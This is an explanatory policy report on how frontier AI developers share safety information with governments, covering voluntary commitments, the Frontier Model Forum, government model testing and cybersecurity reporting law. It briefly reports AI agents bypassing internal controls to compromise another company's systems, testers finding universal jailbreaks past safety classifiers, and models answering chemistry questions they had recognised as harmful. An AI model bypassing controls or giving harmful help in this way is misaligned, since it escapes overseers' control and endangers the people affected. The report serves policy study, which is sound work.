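# Mandatory and Voluntary Sharing of AI Safety Information Between Developers and Governments

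## What AI developers know, and why they may not tell governments

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They test their models before release, use them internally and monitor how customers use them, so they usually learn of a dangerous capability, a security failure or a flaw in the training data before any government does. Sometimes they share this information voluntarily, and sometimes they must do so under laws such as the European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws passed in California, New York and Illinois. People disagree about how much disclosure the law should require and how much a company may withhold as a trade secret.

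CNA, a Singaporean news broadcaster, reported in September 2026 that no broad US federal rule requires AI developers to publicly disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A listed company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. But a company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if there was no breach and no customer was injured.

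### What the developers know

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model performed in their own tests. Much of this stays inside the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risk.

Test results are the least hidden part of what developers know. Companies test, for example, whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and they tend to publish some of the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on what they disclose to the public and found that the results often come with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the test. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already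 seen.

Models that a company uses only internally are much harder for governments to observe than released ones. Customers complain about a released model, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, whatever the company discloses. An internal model produces no such signals. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. These models can also be riskier than public ones. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and they may let an internal model write code on company servers or start training runs.

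Developers can also keep security breaches and unexpected AI behaviour to themselves, unless an outsider is harmed. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. If an agent breaks the same rules only on its developer's own network, there is no outside victim who could report it.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, gives two reasons why a government might want a description of a model's training data. A dataset with many biological sequences may produce a model with dangerous biological skills, and an attacker may have poisoned the data by planting doctored examples to make the model misbehave later. Not disclosing where the data came from can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work.

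### How the information travels, and to whom

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often treat as one activity. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge in several directions. A developer might brief an agency on a new capability before anything has gone wrong, and the agency might tell the developer what it knows about hackers. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority, triggered by a defined event and often required by law.

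The Forum would leave the reporting of near-misses (events that did no harm but easily could have) mostly to voluntary channels. It argues that a very broad duty to report would bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but the concern about trivial reports is fair.

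Government access to models differs from reporting because officials do the testing themselves, so they can find problems that the developer has missed and could not have reported. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for harmful requests and answers. The testers found several ways past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards for all kinds of harmful requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

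It also matters who receives the information. A government that gets it in confidence can act on it without rivals or attackers learning it, provided the government's own security is good. Other developers who learn of a flaw can fix it in their own models. The public can hold a company to its word, but making information public also reveals it to competitors and criminals. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing details of model architecture, training data and upcoming training runs only with governments, and sharing test results, incidents and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. Belfield suggests that a company could announce that its data-centre security is good enough to meet its commitments, but tell only its home government which security level it has reached and how.

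### What counts as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A method for filtering training data can qualify if rivals would gain from knowing it and the company limits who can read it. The method no longer qualifies once the company publishes it.

Much confidential information is not a trade secret. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, describes trade secrets as facts about how a system works that would let another organisation copy it, reducing the company's competitive advantage. Saunders treats internal discussions, and details of safety systems that give no such advantage, as merely confidential. This distinction is informal and not a legal test, but it is important because a company may badly want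 to keep a failed safety test quiet even though the result would be of no use to a rival.

A company that publishes a trade secret loses it permanently, but a company that reports one confidentially to a government agency keeps it as long as the agency doesn't disclose it. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a much better reason to withhold information from the public than from a government, though xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has argued in court that the US Constitution protects trade secrets as property.

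### Why a developer may stay silent

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024). They wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share risk information with governments, and that not all of them could be relied on to share it voluntarily because they had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. Governments have passed several laws since then, but the companies still have those incentives.

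Developers may withhold safety information from governments because they fear lawsuits. A frank incident report is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue, and critics of the industry allege that openness about training data would reveal scraped copyrighted work. Reporting a failure can also damage a company's reputation by attracting bad press. Kolt and colleagues add that developers also fear that commercially sensitive details will reach rivals, and that they will face all of these risks alone if they report first while competitors keep quiet.

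When a developer reports a safety problem, most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that one of six developers discovers how attackers get around a common safeguard. Reporting it costs that developer $5 million in legal exposure, staff time and lost business. The report brings the developer $1 million, perhaps in goodwill, and is worth $3 million to each of the other five, who can now fix the same weakness. If the report does not leak to the attackers, the benefits total $16 million (1 + 5 × 3), so society gains at least $11 million after costs, and more if the fix also protects the public. But the developer itself would lose $4 million by reporting, so it stays silent.

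Now add a penalty F for silence, which the authorities impose with probability p. Silence then costs the developer p × F on average, while reporting still costs it $4 million. The penalty changes the decision only if

p × F > $4 million.

If the authorities catch one silent developer in ten, F has to exceed $40 million. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to CNA. In this example, a single $1 million fine would be too small even if the authorities caught every case. But F can also include losses from customers who leave after a cover-up comes to light and from courts that treat the concealment as an aggravating fact.

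A government can instead change the other numbers. A safe harbour, which is a legal promise not to use a report against its author within stated limits, reduces the $5 million cost. Kolt and colleagues also propose a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute reports receive them. If each of the six developers has one such report to make, a developer that joins bears the $5 million cost, gains $1 million from its own report and $15 million from the others', and ends up $11 million ahead. A developer that stays out gets nothing. Without the rule, it could read the other five reports without contributing and be $4 million better off than if it had contributed. The rule's weakness is that a developer can qualify by submitting something trivial while withholding the damaging finding.

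Penalties also have a drawback, because a company can avoid having to report problems by not looking for them. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) modelled firms that choose how much to learn about the dangers of their products. Mandatory disclosure is better given what firms already know, but firms learn more when they may withhold bad results, so voluntary disclosure could be better overall. Kolt and colleagues worry that a duty to disclose safety tests may similarly deter some AI developers from testing rigorously. A government could respond by requiring the tests too, but that is much more intrusive than requiring reports.

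### The argument that sellers will disclose anyway

Two economists reached a much more optimistic conclusion in 1981. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may not lie but may say as little as he likes. Suppose he says nothing. If the box held three or more apples, he could have said "at least three" and charged more, so it must hold fewer than three. The same reasoning rules out two and one, so the buyer will pay only for an empty box. A seller who foresees this will state the exact number even if no law requires it.

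Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result in a model meant to cover regulated firms and their regulators as well as salesmen and buyers. Suppose that sellers of several different qualities all keep quiet. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they pay each seller the average value of the group. The best seller is worth more than that and gains by disclosing its quality. The average of the remaining sellers then falls, which gives the next best a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence.

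If this held for AI, mandatory disclosure would add little. Governments could treat silence as an admission of poor safety, and safe developers would hurry to prove that they were safe. (A buyer can respond to silence by paying less; a regulator would need something comparable to withhold, such as a licence or a contract.) But the argument holds only if disclosure is free and easy to check, and buyers know that the seller has the information. Milgrom admits that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

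Wan and colleagues found that the average score on their transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index used different questions and included new companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. IBM scored 95, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions, which is roughly what Grossman would predict. On several of the lowest-scoring topics, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to bring improvement. The index covers only public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still be telling a government a lot in confidence.

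Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The 1981 argument does not easily explain this, because everybody knows that a developer has training data. The likely reason is that disclosure helps rivals and plaintiffs. Even a company with clean data therefore has a reason to keep quiet, and outsiders cannot tell it from one with something to hide. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, explained selective disclosure by company managers in much this way.

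Internal models and unreported incidents are a harder case, because outsiders do not know that there is anything to disclose. In the apple example, this is like buyers thinking there is an even chance that the seller has never counted the apples, when a seller who has not counted cannot prove it. A silent seller may then simply not know the number. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, sellers who have counted 42 or more will say so, while those who have counted 41 or fewer will keep quiet and still get the price of about 41 apples, even if the box is empty. If buyers think that only one seller in ten has counted, sellers who have counted 48 or fewer will keep quiet and get almost the price of an average box. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) used this kind of doubt to explain why managers withhold even information that would be of no use to a competitor.

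A government is in the same position as those buyers. It does not know whether a frontier developer is using a stronger model internally, or whether anyone has tested it, so it has little reason to infer anything from the developer's silence. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, since regulators need information to oversee a company and need oversight powers to get that information. Legal powers to demand documents do not fully solve this problem. A 2025 US Senate bill that Kwon and Casper examined would let officials request a developer's code, data and model weights, but the officials would already have to know which company to ask.

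## Developers' voluntary promises to share safety information

AI developers made their first major promises to a government in 2023, when US President Joe Biden's administration asked leading companies to sign a list of voluntary commitments. Seven companies signed in July, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. In the second, companies agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. That covers much of what a government would want to know, but the only definite action required is to set up or join a forum that develops shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" sharing information about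 new capabilities and threats, and companies will engage with governments "as appropriate". Because the commitment has no deadline and no list of events that must be reported, a company could join a forum, never tell a government anything and still reasonably claim to have kept its word.

The sixth commitment, on public reporting, is firmer. Companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety tests they ran, to the extent they could responsibly disclose them. But the commitment covers only publicly released models, so it leaves out the internal models that governments find hardest to observe.

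In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. This time the signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would identify severe risks and what it would do about them.

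Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, signatories will be open with the public about how they carry out their promises. They may hold back information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if the harm from revealing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. They "should still share" the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Belfield's idea of telling only the home government how secure a data centre is would be one way to do this.

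This is a sensible principle, because a company can report a secret in confidence without making it public. But the wording is weaker for governments than for the public, since companies "will" be transparent to the public but "should" share the rest with governments, and only where appropriate. Each company also decides for itself how to weigh commercial harm against social benefit. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so Britain, the summit's co-host, was home to none of the sixteen companies unless Google DeepMind is counted separately from Google. Companies may treat other governments as trusted actors too, but the text does not name any.

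Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promises in the UK government press release that announced them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). He added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the promises.

### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to measure whether companies kept their promises, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored each of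 the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. They attributed many of their disagreements to the commitments' vague wording, which may also make it hard to hold companies to them.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other companies. Results varied widely across the four indicators for the second commitment.

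| What a company's public documents had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 |
| It shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum shares information about risks | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with a government | 2 |

All 16 companies got the first point because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time. Wang and colleagues did not count membership as sharing with the government, since they found no evidence that non-public information passed through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements that let the institute test their models, scored on government sharing. Meta argued that it had met the sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers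 gave it credit for public reporting instead, reasoning that sharing must go beyond information that is already public.

The 14 of 16 companies that scored zero may still have shared information with governments privately, without leaving a public trace. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company that briefed an agency in confidence every week would score zero if it never mentioned the briefings, and in some cases it might not be free to mention them. The scores can also overstate sharing, because OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for agreements that permit access, which do not show how much information changed hands.

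So the study shows little about how much governments were learning in private, but it does establish that the public could not check, more than a year after most of the companies had signed. Much of this secrecy was avoidable. A company could publish how many times it had briefed an agency, and on what general subjects, without revealing anything that would help a rival or a hacker. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies that sign future commitments publish a report after six months on what they did about each one. They praise Anthropic for keeping a web page that lists its actions alongside its commitments, although the page is Anthropic's own account and does not prove that the company met any of them.

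A company that scores well may have already been doing what it promised, so a high score is not clear evidence that the promises changed its behavior. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored higher because their existing practices better matched the commitments.

### Promises that nobody can break

The safety frameworks companies published after Seoul are longer and more technical than the White House commitments, but many have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve of the frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

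The standard behind these very low scores was demanding. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also graded companies on what they had written down, and a company may do more or less than its documents promise. The comparison with what other AI companies had already agreed to do is more damaging, because a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

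Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. It was often unclear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this wording gives the companies flexibility but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have kept their commitments.

It's easy to see why if we compare four versions of a promise. These are invented examples:

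- "We will notify the government within 72 hours if a model passes our threshold for biological risk."
- "We will notify the government as appropriate."
- "We aim to notify the government."
- "We may notify the government."

If a company promises to notify the government of test results within 72 hours, an official could show that it had broken the promise by knowing that it obtained a result on Monday and learning of the result only on Friday. If the promise is to share information "as appropriate", the company can decide whether it has to do anything. A company that "aims" to notify the government breaks its promise only if it never really had that aim, and the evidence for this would be in its staff's thoughts or emails. A company that says it "may" share information cannot break that promise, because the wording also allows it to share nothing.

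A company might have good reasons to avoid committing to a 72-hour reporting deadline. Tests for biological risk are uncertain, thresholds may turn out to be badly chosen, and a firm deadline can force staff to report a result before they understand it. But the company need not leave the whole decision open. It could promise to tell the government about a worrying result within 72 hours and send an analysis when it is ready.

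Vague wording is also becoming more useful to companies as lawmakers start to rely on the frameworks. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. This kind of rule makes a voluntary promise binding, but it also gives the company a reason to weaken the promise in the next version, for example by replacing "will" with "may".

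### Sharing between rivals

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build secure ways for companies and governments to share AI safety information. In March 2025, all of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed its first formal information-sharing agreement. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member companies had spent about a year on the agreement's scope and legal protections. Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a simpler approach. For example, when Anthropic published several ways of jailbreaking models, the Forum made sure that the right researchers at other companies knew about them.

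The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and members can share details of who might attack and how. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. None of the three categories covers the origin or licensing of training data, so members have no obvious way under the agreement to discuss the legal problems with their data.

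A member that receives information may use it only for nine purposes, all connected with safety or security. These include improving its filters, designing new tests, preparing its response to an incident, fixing vulnerabilities in its own systems, and generating artificial training data to correct a known safety gap in a model. For example, if Google DeepMind told OpenAI that a certain training method had produced a model with alarming hacking skills, OpenAI could test its own models for the same problem but could not use the information to build a better product. The Frontier Model Forum also designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and to comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other and agree on.

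In principle, this answers the trade secret objection well. Companies can share sensitive technical information even with direct competitors if a contract limits what the recipients can do with it. Sharing the same information with a government should be easier, because the government doesn't compete with them. But a government has powers that a competitor lacks, and a company may worry much more about a regulator's investigation than about a leak.

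As of May 2026, member companies were sharing information only with each other, and the Forum was still exploring how to share it appropriately with governments. The Forum also planned to bring in other frontier developers. One obvious gap is xAI, which is not a member.

The Frontier Model Forum reported that the first year had produced "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it published very little to support this. Its progress update from about a year after the signing, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, confirmed that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. But it did not publish the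 number of reports, describe any flaw that a member had fixed as a result, or say whether all six companies had contributed. The claim of improvements is plausible, because a list of working jailbreaks helps developers block them. A count of reports in each category would not help attackers, and without one outsiders cannot tell how often members exchange warnings.

We know more about a different use of the Forum. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that in April 2026 the three companies were using the Forum to share information about competitors who copy their models. In this technique, called distillation, a developer collects large numbers of answers from a strong model and uses them to train a cheaper one. The companies argue that this is a safety problem because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. It is also a commercial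 problem, and US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit.

One would expect this from the incentives. Each company gains a lot by learning how to detect the copying and loses little by admitting it was a victim. Getting companies to report their own failures is a much harder test of a voluntary system, and the Forum has not published an example of a member doing so.

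### Letting governments test the models

In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in England, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, though the promise carried no penalty for being late. By late April 2024, three of the four had not provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

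Access has improved since then. The British institute, now the AI Security Institute, was one of the two government testers that found ways past OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters. This sharing was unusually valuable because the companies handed over material that an attacker would want.

In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and renegotiated both agreements to fit its priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. The center did not name Meta or Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, among the signatories.

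The agreements let officials evaluate models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary. The center has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. A model with its normal safeguards may refuse to help with a weapon, which hides how much help it could give. Removing them lets testers measure what the model could do for someone who jailbroke it.

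The announcement is much better evidence of sharing than anything the Forum has published, but it doesn't identify the 40 evaluations, give their results or mention whether a developer delayed or changed a release because of one. The testers also see only the models that developers choose to bring them. An agreement to test models before release doesn't inform the government about a model that the developer intends to keep for itself.

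The American side of the arrangement has since become shaky. The center had no permanent legal basis in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its director Collin Burns had already been forced out after four days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November the administration had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the center's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or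 mute the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some joint work still reaches the public through companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which had developed a chemistry test with the center, published results for about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered a question even when they had recognised that the answer could be used for harm. But a company's benchmark doesn't replace the government's own reports on particular models.

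Even if developers kept every promise they made to the center, the public would now learn almost nothing about it. The same is true of the voluntary safety accord that the White House announced in September 2026, because the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

Supporters of voluntary sharing argue that it is faster than regulation, encourages people to be frank and can change as the technology changes. These are serious arguments, especially for AI, which can change considerably in the time it takes to pass a law.

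The claim that voluntary sharing is fast is easiest to defend for individual warnings. A company that discovers a jailbreak in the morning can tell five competitors by the afternoon, without first deciding whether the discovery meets a legal definition. This may happen often under the Forum's agreement, but the Forum has published no figures. Building the channels has been slow. The Forum took 20 months from its launch to get an agreement among its own members, and 14 months later it was still exploring how to include governments, which had been part of its mandate from the beginning. The testing agreements came sooner, perhaps because a government agency asked for them.

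The argument that companies are more candid when sharing is voluntary has better support. A company is very unlikely to give a model without safeguards to an agency that is looking for reasons to fine it. An ordinary incident-reporting law wouldn't have required companies to share those models either, because no incident had happened. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will tell each other less if joining a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report, and this seems right.

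People are candid when it is safe to be, and voluntary promises do little to make it safe. Pilots who voluntarily report their own mistakes have legal protections, but neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments give developers any. A developer that admits to a serious failure still risks lawsuits and bad publicity, so it will probably share the information that harms it least. The published record fits this expectation. It contains plenty about jailbreaks, outside attackers and foreign copycats, but almost nothing about companies' own mistakes. Developers may have admitted some mistakes confidentially, but a government deciding whether to rely on voluntary sharing can't assume that they have.

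Voluntary arrangements have been adaptable. The US government renegotiated its testing agreements without needing a vote in Congress, and a company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it learns something new. But it can also do so when a promise becomes inconvenient. The Seoul signatories foresaw this and promised to explain publicly any change of approach and their reasons for it. Outsiders can check whether they kept this promise, unlike most of the others they made. Stelling and colleagues did, and found that some commitments appeared to have become weaker without any clear justification.

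## Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure: from voluntary sharing to required reports

The US government has been asking banks, power companies and pipeline operators to share information about cyberattacks since the 1990s, and for most of that time they were free to refuse. In 2022 Congress decided voluntary sharing wasn't enough and passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks. The record of what companies voluntarily tell a government is therefore much longer for cybersecurity than for AI.

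Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport and banking whose failure would endanger a country. The US government divides it into 16 sectors, and private firms own most of it. Officials often put the private share at about 85%, though the origin of that figure is unclear. When hackers get into a power company's network, the company's staff are usually the first to notice, and the government may never find out unless the company chooses to report it.

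For decades the government relied on public-private partnerships, in which companies and agencies cooperated on security, usually voluntarily. In 1998 President Bill Clinton encouraged each sector to set up a centre where companies could pool warnings about attacks, and the financial industry opened one the next year. Voluntary cooperation let companies avoid regulation and gave agencies help from engineers who understood the equipment far better than officials did. One set of rules for dams, hospitals and stock exchanges would also have been hard to write.

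But companies had reasons to keep quiet. A bank that shared details of an attack risked a privacy lawsuit from its customers, an antitrust complaint if the details went to a competitor, and bad press if a journalist obtained them under a public-records law. Companies also had no readily available way to share threat information before Congress acted, according to *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

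### What the 2015 Sharing Act protects

Congress tried to remove these obstacles with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (called the 2015 Sharing Act here because it has the same initials as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA).

The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is a technical fact that helps people recognise an attack, such as the address of a malicious website or a method of getting past a security control. A defensive measure is a way of detecting or stopping an attack, such as a firewall rule that blocks that website. Companies may share both with each other and with the federal government, but only for a cybersecurity purpose. They must first remove any personal information they know is not directly related to the threat.

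Suppose a water company finds a program on an employee's computer that is secretly contacting a server abroad. The company may tell CISA and other water companies the server's address and explain how the program got in. It must leave out the employee's name unless the name would help others recognise the attack.

A company that follows these steps gets several protections, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) sets out:

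- Nobody can successfully sue the company for having shared the information.
- Sharing it with a competitor doesn't violate antitrust law.
- Federal and state public-records laws don't apply to it, so journalists and rivals can't request it.

The Act also lets a company keep trade secret protection for information it shares with the government, and largely stops agencies from using that information to regulate the company. The White House and Seoul commitments give AI developers no such safe harbour.

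The protection applies only to the sharing. Customers could still sue the water company if it had left their data unprotected, but they couldn't sue it for telling CISA about the attack.

Congress also kept the system voluntary. According to the summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1507*, a federal agency may not require a company to share indicators or make a grant or contract depend on sharing, and a company that stays out faces no liability for doing so. Making sharing compulsory would therefore require a new law. The Congressional Research Service lists such a law among Congress's options, perhaps starting with cybersecurity firms and cloud providers, which see attacks on many customers at once.

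### How much did companies share?

The main channel under the Act is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free programme that has run since 2016 and that CISA now manages. Each participant connects its security equipment to a government server, and an indicator that one uploads can reach the others' machines in real time. CISA hides the source's identity, so a company can warn others about an attack without revealing that it was the target.

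The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, has repeatedly audited the programme. The figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. Participants include federal agencies as well as companies, states and other outside bodies. The last column combines indicators with defensive measures.

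| Year | Participants | Indicators and measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The programme had only 252 participants from outside the federal government at its peak, and only 87 by 2024, in a country with hundreds of thousands of infrastructure firms. Some of the 252 were industry centres that pass information on to their own members, so the programme reached more companies than had joined it.

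The number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The agency had supplied about 9 million indicators, and it stopped because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into CISA's. The auditors did not name the agency, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

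The recovery in 2024 is just as fragile because it depended on one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million, not much higher than in 2023. The total also adds the collections together, so it probably counts many indicators twice.

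The auditors blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA, which had no strategy for recruiting and keeping them. In May 2022 CISA stopped promoting the programme and never explained why. One major organisation found out about the programme only through its own research. The pause in promotion can't explain the biggest loss, because half of the participants had already left between 2020 and 2021.

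The quality of the information is probably part of the explanation. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving it. Participants told CISA that they could cope with the volume of indicators but struggled to pick out the ones relevant to their own sector. CISA has since started scoring each indicator so that participants can filter them. In the latest review, auditors approached 135 private participants, and the ten who answered their questions said the programme was useful. However, organisations that still use a system are more likely to answer questions about it.

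This programme is only one of the ways agencies and companies exchange warnings under the Act. They also use FBI alerts, briefings, a Treasury data feed for banks and devices at the edges of energy companies' networks. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines the findings of seven inspectors general, concluded that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. The inspectors found no known harm to anyone's privacy, one of the main worries when Congress debated the Act.

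Still, the figures suggest that a safe harbour alone won't get companies to share. The Act removed much of the legal risk and CISA charged nothing, but few companies joined and even fewer contributed much. A company had little to gain from contributing, since it could receive everyone else's indicators without supplying any of its own. The programme has no reciprocity rule like the one Kolt and colleagues propose for AI. Even federal agencies, which don't face the same risk of customer lawsuits, have been reluctant to add their information to the collection that companies can see.

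### Colonial Pipeline and the end of voluntary guidance

On 7 May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had got into the company's network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, and locked some of the company's business systems. As a precaution, Colonial shut down its pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Petrol stations in several states ran out of fuel before service recovered. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

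Colonial told the FBI about the attack on the first day, and the FBI brought in CISA, the agency responsible for warning other pipeline companies. A few days later Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, told senators that Colonial hadn't contacted the agency directly and that he didn't think it would have done so without the FBI. Colonial hadn't tried to hide the attack, and it couldn't have hidden the closure of such a large pipeline. But a company that had paid the ransom quickly and kept the fuel flowing could have told no one.

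The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Before the attack, its pipeline security guidelines were voluntary. Companies could also refuse or postpone its security reviews, and Colonial had postponed one.

Within three weeks of the attack the TSA issued a binding directive to the operators of the most important pipelines, about 100 companies. They had to:

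- report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, a limit the TSA later relaxed to 24;
- appoint a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any time;
- compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines and report any gaps within 30 days.

A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware and a plan for recovering from an attack. Pipeline companies complained that it was too rigid and that some requirements, suited to office computers, could disrupt the equipment that controls a pipeline. The TSA largely accepted these complaints. In July 2022 it replaced the detailed instructions with a list of required results and let companies choose how to achieve them, subject to its approval.

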